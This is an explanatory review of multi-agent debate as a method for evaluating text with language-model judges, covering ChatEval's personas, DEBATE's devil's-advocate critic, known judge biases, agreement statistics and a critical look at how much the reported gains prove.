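# Multi-agent debate as an evaluation method, and its dependence on hand-written personas

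## How language models judge text, and what debate adds

Multi-agent debate is a method of evaluating text automatically. Several instances of a large language model (LLM), each with its own prompt, judge the same summary, answer or translation. They then read one another's judgments and may revise their own, and a fixed rule combines the results into one score or choice. Most designers give each instance a side to argue or a persona, which is a passage in the prompt describing a character and its priorities. The method extends a simpler one in which a single prompted model scores the text. Researchers assess both methods by their human alignment, meaning how closely the scores or choices match those of human raters. It is still unclear how much debate adds over a single model, and how much of any gain depends on personas hand-written for one task.

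### Why open-ended text is hard to score

A news summary can't be graded against an answer key, as a multiple-choice answer can, because many different summaries of one article can be good. Older automatic metrics instead compare a new text with a reference text that a person has written. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, count the words and short word sequences that the two texts share. Shared words are a poor guide to meaning. If the reference is "The council rejected the budget", then "The council approved the budget" shares four of its five words and is false, while "Councillors voted down the spending plan" shares one and is true.

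ROUGE scores correlate only weakly with human ratings in SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people have rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) reports average rank correlations of 0.165 to 0.205 for three versions of ROUGE, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

People judge text better than language models do, but they cost more. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages on five criteria and give a written reason for each choice. A comparison took 12 minutes on average, which at about $25 an hour comes to roughly $5, and the benchmark contains 2,205 comparisons.

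People also disagree with each other, so the human judgments that an automatic evaluator has to match are noisy. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected votes on chatbot answers from 58 raters, mostly graduate students. Two raters agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner, but only 63% of the time when votes for a tie were included.

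### The single judge

An LLM judge is a language model with a prompt that asks it to score a text or to choose the better of two. For scoring, a minimal prompt might run:

> Rate the summary below for coherence, from 1 (disconnected sentences) to 5 (one well-organised account). Explain your rating in two sentences, then give the number.

The article and the summary follow. For a comparison:

> Below are a question and two answers, A and B. Which one answers the question better? Ignore their order and length. Explain briefly, then write A, B or "tie".

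Each form has its drawback. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared, while separate scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. Their main result was encouraging, though, because GPT-4's choices matched those of human raters in 85% of cases without ties, slightly more often than the raters matched each other. Using model judges is also cheap. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paid $77.81 to have two models score answers from 20 systems to 100 questions, and estimated that human annotation would cost $5,000 to $7,500.

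Relying on a single judge is open to objection because such judges have well-documented biases. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, often first. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer text even when the extra length adds nothing. Self-preference is a bias towards the judge model's own output. Bandwagon bias is a tendency to agree with whatever the prompt presents as the majority view, which matters in debate because agents read each other's verdicts. Authority bias is undue trust in text that carries a citation, real or fake. Sentiment bias is a reaction to emotional tone instead of content. Chain-of-thought bias is a change in verdict depending on whether the judge has to reason step by step before answering.

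Some of these biases have shrunk. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers and found that GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran a comparable test and subtracted the share of verdicts that change when the same prompt is sent twice. After this correction, swapping flipped 37% of verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o, but at most 6% for five models from 2026. The newer models also mark padding down. They still shift away from a better answer when it is rewritten in an emotional tone or given an invented citation, although Lukassen and colleagues concede that marking down an implausible citation may be sound judgment.

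Self-preference seems more persistent. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on answers of nearly equal quality, so that a judge had no good reason to pick its own, and found that more capable models were no less biased and sometimes more so. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges favored a model from their own family by 5 to 11 percentage points in nine of twelve such pairings.

Some biases can be corrected without a panel. For position bias, one can run the judge twice, reversing the order of the answers, and declare a winner only when both runs agree. The first debate evaluators ran on older models, so some of the problems they were meant to fix have since become smaller or have simpler fixes.

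The single judge that later work usually takes as its comparison is G-Eval. Liu and colleagues give the model a description of the task and a definition of one dimension, that is, one named aspect of quality such as coherence. The model first writes its own list of evaluation steps. Those steps then go back into the prompt together with the article and the summary, and the model fills in a form with a score. Because models tend to return whole numbers, and often the same one, G-Eval weights each possible score by the probability that the model assigns to it:

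score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

If the model gives probability 0.1 to a score of 2, 0.6 to a 3 and 0.3 to a 4, the weighted average score is 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.2. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so they were estimated from 20 samples.

With GPT-4, G-Eval reached an average correlation of 0.514 with human judgments on SummEval, far above ROUGE. But simply asking GPT-4 for a score from 1 to 5 reached 0.479, while the full procedure with GPT-3.5 reached only 0.401. The choice of model affected the correlation more than the procedure did, which matters when comparing evaluators that run on different models. G-Eval also gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than human-written ones, even when human judges preferred the human-written summaries. Liu and colleagues treat that finding as preliminary because the judges agreed very little on those comparisons.

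### What a debate evaluator consists of

A debate evaluator replaces the single judge with a panel of agents that evaluate the same text. Each agent is an instance of a language model with its own prompt and its own view of the conversation.

The designer first chooses the base model, which is the language model that runs the agents. One model can play every agent, or each agent can run on a different one. The designer then distinguishes the agents by persona or stance. A persona might describe a nurse who checks medical claims, or a general reader who wants plain language. A stance is a narrower instruction to take a particular attitude or position, such as "score strictly" or "argue that this summary is unfaithful". The designer also chooses the dimensions the agents will score, and decides whether every agent scores all of them or each agent scores one.

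Debate systems also differ in what each agent sees. Agents can speak in turn, each reading everything so far, but the first speaker may then steer the others. They can also write at the same time and read the results only in the following round, or read a summary instead of the full exchange. The number of rounds sets how often they may revise. At the end, the system takes a majority vote for choices or an average for scores, or a final judge reads the whole discussion and decides. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, count roughly a dozen such interacting decisions in any debate system, so two systems called debate may have little in common.

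Suppose three agents rate a summary of a medical article for accuracy and give it 4, 4 and 2. The third explains that the summary mentions a dose that appears nowhere in the article. In the second round, the other two check the article, confirm the error, and lower their scores to 3 and 2. The average drops from 3.3 to 2.3. A plain vote or average could not have produced this correction, because the other two agents would never have received the third's explanation. But the debate procedure does not guarantee this improvement. The third agent might instead have raised its score to 4 to match the others, which would have made the panel's average less accurate than it was before the debate.

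Proponents of debate base their case on how people evaluate text. In *ChatEval*, an early panel with written personas, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) note that it is good practice in human evaluation to use several annotators, because a single perspective can make results biased and unstable. They add that different readers notice different things. Yu (2025) argues similarly in *When AIs Judge AIs*, a review of the field, that one judge represents one perspective, and that agents in the roles of expert, critic and defender can apply different criteria.

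If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). If they all err on the same texts, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the two extra judges add cost but no accuracy. The benefit of majority voting therefore depends on how far the judges' errors overlap.

Language-model judges often make the same errors. Mikhailov and colleagues took the five best of their twelve judges and found that when one was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, against 38% overall. A majority vote of the five was 68.2% accurate, just under the 68.8% of the best judge alone. These judges had no personas and did not talk to each other, so the result doesn't count directly against debate, but it gives more reason to check whether a debating panel beats its best single judge. Four of the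 five came from different companies' model families than the strongest judge, but that alone did not make their errors independent. A panel that runs on one base model has to get its variety from the prompts or the discussion.

### Measuring agreement with people

The suitable measure depends on whether the evaluator chooses between texts or scores them. For choices, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which the evaluator picks what the human raters picked. Accuracy is easy to understand but also easy to inflate. In the multilingual benchmark of Mikhailov and colleagues, where ties are very common on some criteria, a rule that always gives the most frequent human answer reaches 66.0% accuracy, which is higher than the accuracy of eleven of the twelve judges.

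Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ that one would expect if both sides kept their overall habits but answered at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In an example with 100 pairs of answers, human raters prefer A in 60 and B in 40, while the judge prefers A in 70 and B in 30. Both prefer A in 50 pairs and B in 20, so their observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.70. By chance, they would both choose A in 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 of cases and B in 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so their expected agreement, pₑ, is 0.54. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement. A judge that always chose A would have an accuracy of 60% but a kappa of 0.

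No one should expect a perfect score on either measure. On the benchmark that Chan and colleagues used, three individual human annotators had accuracies of 68.8%, 70% and 76.3%.

For scores, the usual measure is Spearman correlation, written ρ. One ranks the texts by human score and again by the evaluator's score, takes the difference d between the two ranks of each text, and computes, for n texts without ties,

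ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result ranges from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order) and depends only on how the texts are ordered. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) uses the scores themselves. It is the square root of the average squared difference between the evaluator's score and the human score for each text. RMSE is in the same units as the scores, and lower is better.

The two can point in opposite directions, as a set of invented scores on a scale from 1 to 5 makes plain.

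| Text | Human raters | Evaluator X | Evaluator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Spearman ρ | | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| RMSE | | 1.82 | 0.45 |

Evaluator X ranks the texts in the same order as the human raters but scores each one at least a point and a half below the human score. Evaluator Y swaps two pairs of adjacent texts but stays within half a point of every human score. X is therefore more useful for finding out which of five systems writes best. If a publisher accepts only texts that score 3 or more, Y is more useful, because X would reject three texts that the human raters would accept.

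Real evaluators can also give similar scores on average but rank texts differently. The two models that Yang and colleagues used for scoring differed by only 0.54 points on average on a ten-point scale, but their rank correlation was a moderate 0.658. The level of the scores needs particular attention with panels, because telling one agent to be severe can lower the panel's average score for every text without changing the order of the texts, and therefore without changing the Spearman correlation.

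## ChatEval: a panel of judges with written personas

ChatEval was one of the first evaluators in which agents with written personas discuss texts before scoring them. Chan and colleagues released it in August 2023 and published a revised version in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Designers of newer systems still contrast their work with it. In *CollabEval*, for example, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) single it out among earlier panels and object that such systems often lack flexibility and efficiency. In ChatEval's main experiments, all agents on a panel use the same base model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

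### One template, five personas

All the agents receive the same prompt template. It contains a question, two answers to compare, and an instruction to rate each answer from 1 to 10, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. It also states that other referees have the same task, and includes an instruction to discuss with them and think critically before making a final judgment. Two slots follow, one for the discussion so far and one for the persona. The template ends with a request, addressed to the agent by name, for a short, clear contribution. The single baseline judge gets the same template without the discussion and the persona.

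In the example configuration from Chan and colleagues' released code, the instructions change in the last round to require each agent to explain its evaluation first and then give one score per answer. They also remind the agents that their scores need not match those of the other referees.

Chan and colleagues wrote five personas, each two or three sentences long:

| Persona | Interests or expertise | Instructions for the discussion |
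|---|---|---|
| General Public | The story, and updates on "the investigation" | Think critically and choose the better answer first |
| Critic | Fluent writing, clear sentences, good wording "in summary writing" | Question the others' judgments, and offer an alternative if the answers are level |
| News Author | Consistency with the original article | Help the others decide |
| Psychologist | Human behavior and mental processes | Help the others decide |
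| Scientist | Scientific method, critical thinking, problem-solving | Help the others decide |

The General Public, Critic and News Author personas come from *Large Language Models are Diverse Role-Players for Summarization Evaluation* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2023), in which role-players vote on news summaries but do not discuss them. This is why ChatEval's prompts for judging answers to general questions contain stray mentions of an investigation and an original article.

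These texts give the agents rules of conduct as well as points of view. The Critic has to challenge the other agents, whatever its own judgment of the answers, and the General Public has to commit to a choice. Adding these personas therefore changes both how the agents argue and what they look for, which complicates the test of personas described below.

### What each agent reads

Chan and colleagues use the term communication strategy for the rule that decides which messages enter an agent's history. Agent n has a history Hₙ, and when its turn comes it produces a message

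hₙ = Dₙ(Hₙ)

where Dₙ is the base model with that agent's prompt. The strategies differ in when hₙ reaches the other agents, and in what form.

Under one-by-one, the agents speak in a fixed order and each message enters the discussion immediately. Under simultaneous-talk, the system collects the messages of a round in a buffer and adds the buffer to every agent's history only when the round is over. Simultaneous-talk-with-summarizer follows the same timing, but an additional model condenses the messages and the agents read only its summary. For a panel of three agents named Alice, Bob and Carol, who speak in that order, the strategies work out as follows:

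| Strategy | Carol has read, before her first message | Alice has read, before her second message |
|---|---|---|
| One-by-one | Alice's and Bob's first messages | The first round in full |
| Simultaneous-talk | Nothing | The first round in full |
| Simultaneous-talk-with-summarizer | Nothing | A summary of the first round |

The published pseudocode for one-by-one does not quite match this description. Read literally, it passes each message only to agents later in the order, so the first speaker would never receive a message. In the paper's example, however, the first speaker responds to the others, so the program presumably works as described in the text.

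After the last round, the system takes a majority vote or averages the scores, without asking the agents to reach a consensus. The released code includes an example in which two agents judge two answers about consumer behavior. The General Public scores the answers 8 and 9, and the Critic scores them 8 and 8. The second answer wins on average, 8.5 to 8.0, but a vote would have ended with one vote for the second answer and one for a tie. The Critic's explanation opens with the same sentence as the General Public's and paraphrases most of the rest, so its judgment is hardly independent.

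### A debate about stress

The most detailed example in the paper concerns the question "What are the most effective ways to deal with stress?" One answer lists seven tips, such as exercise, sleep and a healthy diet. The other lists eight, which largely overlap with the first seven but add mindfulness and a few specific relaxation techniques. The human annotators rated the two answers a tie.

Alice first prefers the longer answer because it is slightly more detailed. Bob agrees but points out that the shorter answer is more concise, and asks which quality would help the reader more. Carol finds both answers equally consistent with the question and therefore equally valuable. In the next round, Alice still leans towards the longer answer. Bob replies that someone who feels overwhelmed might prefer short advice and someone looking for options might prefer detail, and Carol sides with him. The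 exchange ends with a statement that both answers are equally good, and the system records a tie, which matches the annotators' judgment.

Chan and colleagues see several human-like behaviors here: an opening statement, an alternative proposal, the defense of a position, and a search for consensus. The prompts may account for much of this. The paper does not specify which persona each agent has, but Bob's lines fit the Critic, who must question the others and propose an alternative when the answers are equally good. Carol's remark about consistency fits the News Author. The discussion adds no new facts, and no agent finds an error that the others had missed. The panel moves from a slight preference to a tie by agreeing that the choice depends on the reader. That is a reasonable way to reach a tie, but one selected example can't show how often discussion corrects a wrong judgment or persuades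 an agent to abandon a correct one.

### Results on 80 questions

Chan and colleagues ran their main test on a benchmark from *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023). It has 80 open-ended questions in nine categories, including coding, writing and common sense, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. Three of that paper's authors independently labelled each pair as a win, a tie or a loss, and the majority label counts as correct. The three annotators average 71.7% accuracy against the majority label, which is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote helps form the majority.

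A judge with position bias does poorly on this benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that swapping the two answers changed GPT-3.5's verdict on 66 of the 80 questions and GPT-4's on 37. They reduced the bias with a calibrated single judge, which explains its evaluation before giving scores, does so three times for each order of the answers, and averages the results. ChatEval also corrects for position in both its panel and its single judge, so that correction does not explain the difference between them.

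The default panel has two agents, who speak one by one for two rounds. In the August 2023 version, accuracy rose from 53.8% for a single GPT-3.5 judge to 60.0% for the panel, and from 61.3% to 63.8% with GPT-4. The ICLR version reports averages over five runs and adds an ensemble, in which judges with different personas score the answers separately and the system averages their scores:

| Evaluator | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-3.5 kappa | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 kappa |
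|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 53.7% | 0.27 | 60.8% | 0.36 |
| Ensemble with personas, no discussion | 55.5% | 0.29 | 61.5% | 0.38 |
| ChatEval | 60.0% | 0.30 | 63.8% | 0.40 |
| Calibrated single judge (Wang and colleagues) | 58.7% | 0.31 | 62.5% | 0.37 |

Accuracy barely changed between the two versions, but the GPT-3.5 panel's kappa fell from 0.33 to 0.30. The single judge's kappa is 0.27, so the panel's improvement over it looks much smaller after correcting for chance agreement.

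Chan and colleagues write that ChatEval surpasses the best results of the calibrated single judge with both base models. For GPT-3.5, this is true of accuracy but not kappa, and it depends on which version of the calibrated judge is used for comparison. Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that asks GPT-3.5 to name the better answer directly instead of scoring both. With the same repeated sampling in both orders, this judge reached 60.3% accuracy and a kappa of 0.35. A single GPT-3.5 judge with no personas or discussion therefore did at least as well as the ChatEval panel on the same questions.

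The panel also costs more. With GPT-4, the single judge cost $2.90 and took 10 minutes to evaluate the benchmark, while ChatEval cost $12.30 and took 36 minutes. The calibrated GPT-4 judge cost $6.38. All three are far below the $90 that Chan and colleagues estimate for three human annotators. Qian and colleagues reduce costs in their own system by having the agents discuss only when their independent verdicts differ.

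### How much 80 questions can prove

On the benchmark's 80 questions, debate raised the number of correct judgments from 43 to 48 (53.8% to 60.0%) with GPT-3.5 and from 49 to 51 (61.3% to 63.8%) with GPT-4.

Because both evaluators judged the same questions, the appropriate check is an exact paired test (McNemar's test). It ignores questions that both got right or both got wrong, since these do not show which is better. Suppose debate alone is right on b questions and the single judge alone is right on c. If neither method were better, each of these b + c questions would be equally likely to favor either one. The p-value is the probability that, if so, the split would be at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

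The published totals fix b − c at 5 for GPT-3.5 but do not reveal b and c separately. The most favorable case for debate is that it corrected five of the single judge's errors and introduced none of its own. All five coins then land on the same side, and

p = 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625

Any other split with the same net gain is weaker evidence:

| Only debate right | Only single judge right | Net gain | p (two-sided) |
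|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 0.180 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.302 |

A net gain of five questions therefore can't reach the conventional threshold, no matter how the individual judgments came out. A one-sided test, which counts only outcomes in favor of debate, would reach it only if debate had introduced no errors. For GPT-4's gain of two questions, the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.5.

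Across the five runs in the ICLR version, ChatEval's accuracy varies little, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points for both base models. But every run uses the same 80 questions, so the repetitions are little evidence of how the panel would do on 80 others. The uncertainty from the choice of questions is much larger. For an accuracy of 60%, an approximate 95% interval runs from 49% to 71%.

There is some evidence that the gain is real, because debate helped all four base models that Chan and colleagues tried. Among smaller open models, Llama2-Chat-7B improved from 37.5% to 40.0% and Vicuna-7B from 45.0% to 52.3%. It would be a little surprising for all four to improve by chance, but they faced the same questions and labels, so their results are not independent. A larger benchmark would have been more informative. If the panel and the single judge differed in correctness on a fifth of the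 questions, detecting a true gain of six points with 80% probability would take roughly 400 questions.

### Does the panel need different personas?

The ChatEval paper is best known for claiming that diverse personas are essential. To test this, Chan and colleagues gave both GPT-3.5 agents the same neutral line, which introduces the agent as an "Annotator" and one of the referees, and left the rest of the prompts unchanged. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.8%, matching the single judge, and kappa fell to 0.25, below the single judge's 0.27.

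Together with the ensemble, this gives a rough picture of what personas and discussion each contribute with GPT-3.5:

| | No discussion | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| No distinct personas | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Distinct personas | 55.5% | 60.0% |

Taken at face value, neither different personas nor discussion does much alone, but the two work well together. That would make sense, since agents with the same outlook have little to discuss, and agents who never talk can't use each other's observations. But the four cells are not perfectly comparable, because the ensemble cost exactly three times as much as the single judge, which suggests that it used three judges rather than two. The figure for identical personas has no reported spread over repeated runs, and it again differs from the full panel's by five questions, so the calculation above applies here too.

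A more basic difficulty is that Chan and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to 0. At that setting the model picks the most probable next word each time. With almost no randomness, two agents with the same persona differ only in the chat history they see and perhaps in their names. The first agent gives more or less the single judge's answer, and the second reads that answer and continues from it. One would expect such a panel to perform like a single judge, whether or not personas are useful.

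The experiment therefore shows that a panel of near-copies gains nothing, but not that a panel needs a critic or a member of the public. Other sources of variety might have worked as well, such as a higher temperature, differently worded neutral prompts, or different base models. Wang and colleagues saw a related effect with their single judge. Repeated sampling helped less at a temperature of 0.2 than at 0.6 or 1.0, because the samples at 0.2 had too little randomness. The neutral line also removes the Critic's instruction to question the others, so the drop might come from losing an argumentative agent and have little to do with the character it plays. A useful control would keep that instruction and remove the character.

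In one experiment, Chan and colleagues varied the content of the personas by assembling separate panels for coding, writing, knowledge and generic questions. The coding panel, for example, included a persona of Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python. Each specialist panel matched or beat the others on its own type of question, and the generic panel did well overall. We would expect this pattern if a persona's expertise mattered. But the 80 questions were split among nine categories, leaving about nine in each, so a single question can shift a panel's score in a category by around 11 points.

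In the August 2023 experiments with GPT-3.5, accuracy rose with panel size to a peak of 62.5% with three and four different personas, then declined with five. Each additional persona also added an agent, so the improvement may come partly from averaging more judgments. Wang and colleagues' single judge, which used no personas, improved from 53.2% with three samples to 55.6% with six.

Chan and colleagues varied the number of discussion rounds from one to five and found no clear upward trend in performance, which they attribute to the growing length of the discussion each agent has to read. In the one-by-one format, later speakers can already respond to earlier ones in the first round, so a single round may provide much of the benefit.

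The comparison of communication strategies changed between versions. In the August 2023 version, with three agents and two rounds, one-by-one reached 60% and both forms of simultaneous talk reached 55%. That version also reports 62.5% for what appears to be the same one-by-one setup in its panel-size experiment. In the ICLR version, all three strategies peak between 60.0% and 62.5%, and the one with a summarizer benefits most steadily from larger panels and more rounds. These differences are only two to four questions, so they give little reason to prefer one strategy.

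### Scoring dialogue on Topical-Chat

Topical-Chat gives more detailed results because it has more items and scores them on separate dimensions. It is a collection of conversations in which speakers draw on interesting facts. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) describes the rated portion as 60 conversations with six possible replies each, four from a language model and two from people, for a total of 360 replies. Chan and colleagues used four of the rated dimensions: naturalness, coherence, engagingness, and groundedness (whether the reply is based on the fact provided). The table shows Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

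| Evaluator | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, single judge | 0.474 | 0.527 | 0.599 | 0.576 | 0.544 |
| GPT-3.5, ensemble | 0.421 | 0.486 | 0.611 | 0.661 | 0.545 |
| GPT-3.5, ChatEval | 0.441 | 0.500 | 0.664 | 0.602 | 0.552 |
| GPT-4, single judge | 0.532 | 0.591 | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4, ensemble | 0.512 | 0.607 | 0.755 | 0.781 | 0.664 |
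| GPT-4, ChatEval | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.765 | 0.722 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4, G-Eval | 0.565 | 0.605 | 0.631 | 0.551 | 0.588 |

Debate raised the average with both base models, but not on every dimension. With GPT-3.5, the panel did worse than the single judge on naturalness and coherence. With GPT-4, it did worse on groundedness, where the correlation dropped from 0.774 to 0.722. This loss counts somewhat against the method, since groundedness is the most factual of the four dimensions and the one where an agent could most easily cite concrete evidence. Most of GPT-4's average gain comes from naturalness, and the panel and the single judge are practically level over the other three dimensions together.

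People often cite ChatEval for an improvement of 10 to 16%, which Yu, for instance, describes as a gain over single-agent prompting. The figures come from the comparison with G-Eval, where the average Spearman correlation rises from 0.588 to 0.684, or 16.3%. G-Eval is a single judge, but it also uses a different prompt and scoring procedure. ChatEval's own single judge, which shares the panel's base model and template, reaches 0.658, so most of the gain over G-Eval is present without any debate. The panel improves on that single judge by 0.026, or about 4%, and with GPT-3.5 by 1.5%.

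The lower figure, 10%, is the rise in Kendall's tau, another measure of how well two rankings agree, from 0.575 for G-Eval to 0.632 for ChatEval. But *OpeNLGauge* (2025) lists the same G-Eval values as Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line. If that label is correct, the 10% compares two different statistics and has no clear meaning. The groundedness results give the Pearson label some support. Kendall's tau is usually lower than Spearman's correlation on the same data, but for G-Eval with GPT-3.5 the value reported as tau is 0.586, while Spearman's correlation is 0.567.

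*OpeNLGauge* also reports an average Spearman correlation of 0.746 for a single GPT-4 judge on Topical-Chat, well above the GPT-4 panel's 0.684. The prompts differ, and the GPT-4 versions may too, so this is not a controlled test of debate. Still, the gap between the two single GPT-4 judges (0.658 and 0.746) is more than three times the gain that Chan and colleagues got by adding personas and discussion.

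## DEBATE and CourtEval: judges told to attack or defend a score

In ChatEval, the Critic is one of several equal agents that all score the answers. In two later systems, one agent scores the text and another looks for fault with that score. *DEBATE* (Kim, Kim and Yoon, 2024) introduced this arrangement for scoring text, and *CourtEval* (Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar, 2025) added an agent that answers the critic. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. But *DEBATE* includes a still-useful experiment that changes almost nothing except the wording of one role.

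### How DEBATE works

The idea comes from research on groups of people. Members of a group may hold back their doubts to agree, which psychologists call groupthink. One remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who must argue against the prevailing opinion. Kim and colleagues modelled their panel on a 1997 article by Colin MacDougall and Frances Baum about devil's advocates in focus groups.

DEBATE has three agents, which share one base model. The Scorer rates a text on one dimension, the Critic examines the rating, and the Commander passes messages between them and keeps the history of the exchange. The procedure runs as follows:

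1. The Commander sends the Scorer the text and a definition of the dimension, in a template adapted from G-Eval.
2. The Scorer returns a score and its reasons, which the Commander forwards to the Critic.
3. If the Critic replies "NO ISSUE", the debate ends.
4. Otherwise the Scorer reads the criticism and gives a new score, which goes back to the Critic.
5. After a fixed maximum number of rounds, the debate ends even if the two still disagree.

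The Scorer's latest score is the result. There is no vote or average, and the Critic can affect the outcome only by persuading the Scorer.

The Critic attacks the score rather than the text, so its criticism can raise a score as well as lower it. Critics in other systems attack the text itself. In *MADRAG* (2026), which scores essays, the prompt for the "Skeptic" forbids any mention of an essay's positive aspects.

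### One summary, two critics

Kim and colleagues show how the wording of the Critic's prompt affects the evaluation of one summary, about a quarrel between the football pundit Paul Merson and the player Andros Townsend. Human raters gave the summary 5 out of 5 for fluency. The Scorer initially gave it 1 because it writes names in lower case and has a stray space before an apostrophe.

In one version, the Critic gets a neutral prompt to judge whether the score is accurate. It agrees that the errors justify a deduction but doubts that the score should be as low as 1. The Scorer raises the score to 2, and the Critic accepts.

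In the other version, the Critic plays devil's advocate. It calls the score overly harsh because the message is clear, the errors are small, and the summary quotes a tweet, where informal writing is normal. The Scorer then adopts what it calls a more lenient perspective. It concedes that a 5 would traditionally mean no errors but argues for a more holistic approach, and the final score is 5.

The devil's advocate reached the human score without finding anything new. Both Critics identified the same errors but differed in how hard they pressed the Scorer to overlook them. The point about the tweet is also weak, because the names in the sentence the Critic quotes from it are correctly capitalised. A Scorer that moves four points after one exchange could presumably be talked out of a good score just as quickly. In the paper's only other worked example, a remark about aliens in a conversation,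 the devil's advocate again raises a score that started too low.

### DEBATE's results

The main tests used Topical-Chat and SummEval, which has 16 summaries of each of 100 articles. Kim and colleagues computed correlations with human ratings separately for each article or conversation and then averaged them. The table gives Spearman correlations averaged over four dimensions. The neutral critic version, described above, uses the same three agents with a milder prompt.

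| Evaluator | SummEval, GPT-3.5 | SummEval, GPT-4 | Topical-Chat, GPT-3.5 | Topical-Chat, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval (single judge) | 0.387 | 0.533 | 0.394 | 0.623 |
| ChatEval | – | 0.528 | – | 0.653 |
| Neutral critic | 0.350 | 0.507 | 0.363 | 0.649 |
| DEBATE | 0.472 | 0.597 | 0.452 | 0.729 |

DEBATE also beat G-Eval with Gemini Pro, by 0.421 to 0.290 on SummEval and 0.418 to 0.324 on Topical-Chat. The other baselines, all older metrics, scored lower than DEBATE with GPT-4.

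Kim and colleagues could not reproduce G-Eval's published results exactly, which they attribute to undisclosed prompts, an inconsistent temperature setting and changes to the models. But with GPT-4, their G-Eval did slightly better on SummEval than the original (0.533 against 0.514), so a weakened baseline does not explain DEBATE's lead there. On Topical-Chat, DEBATE did no better than the single GPT-4 judge in *OpeNLGauge* (0.746), though the two correlations may have been averaged differently.

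The comparison with the neutral critic is more informative. Kim and colleagues describe this version as at least on a par with G-Eval, but its average Spearman correlation is lower in three of the four columns. Adding a second agent that is free to agree therefore had little or no benefit. Telling that agent to object raised the correlation by 0.08 to 0.12.

The improvement varies by dimension and model. With GPT-4 on SummEval, the devil's advocate improved on the neutral critic by 0.132 on fluency and 0.124 on coherence, but by only 0.015 on consistency, which measures whether a summary is faithful to its article. The small gain on consistency may be surprising, since an adversary could point to specific false statements. With GPT-3.5, the gain on consistency was 0.162. On Topical-Chat, the neutral critic was the better judge of engagingness with both models.

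### How harsh the critic is told to be

To test harshness itself, Kim and colleagues wrote four versions of the Critic's prompt and ran them with GPT-4 on SummEval:

| Version | Instruction | When the Critic may approve the score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Say whether the score is really accurate | It finds the score acceptable |
| Weakly negative | Play devil's advocate and criticize constructively if there is reason to | It finds the score "absolutely acceptable" |
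| Moderately negative | Play devil's advocate, "assess leniently", and give feedback on any problem | It finds nothing to criticize |
| Strictly negative (DEBATE) | Play devil's advocate and criticize the score "as much as possible" | Not stated |

DEBATE reports that performance improved as the Critic became harsher. The mildest Critic scored 0.507 and the harshest 0.597, as shown in the earlier table, while the two middle versions appear only in a chart. That difference of 0.090 is larger than DEBATE's 0.064 advantage over G-Eval on the same data. A designer who built the same panel with a politer Critic would have concluded that debate does not help.

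It is less clear that harshness caused the difference. The "moderately negative" prompt asks for leniency, which arguably makes it milder than the "weakly negative" one. The versions also differ in how easily the Critic can end the debate. As the prompts go from plain to strict, the condition for approving a score becomes more demanding and then disappears, so a harsher Critic probably makes the Scorer reconsider more often. Reconsidering may itself help, because DEBATE's average performance rose with the maximum number of rounds up to four, then fell slightly at five. The paper does not report how many rounds each version used, and it has no control in which the Scorer reconsiders without criticism.

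The stopping rule is also unclear. The published algorithm stops when it finds "NO ISSUE", but the three milder prompts specify "NO_ISSUES", with an underscore. A program that followed both literally would miss the approval and continue to the last round. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) warn about this kind of problem in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They found that structured debate can change many verdicts, but argue that the changes can't be attributed to deliberation without logs of how the program read each reply.

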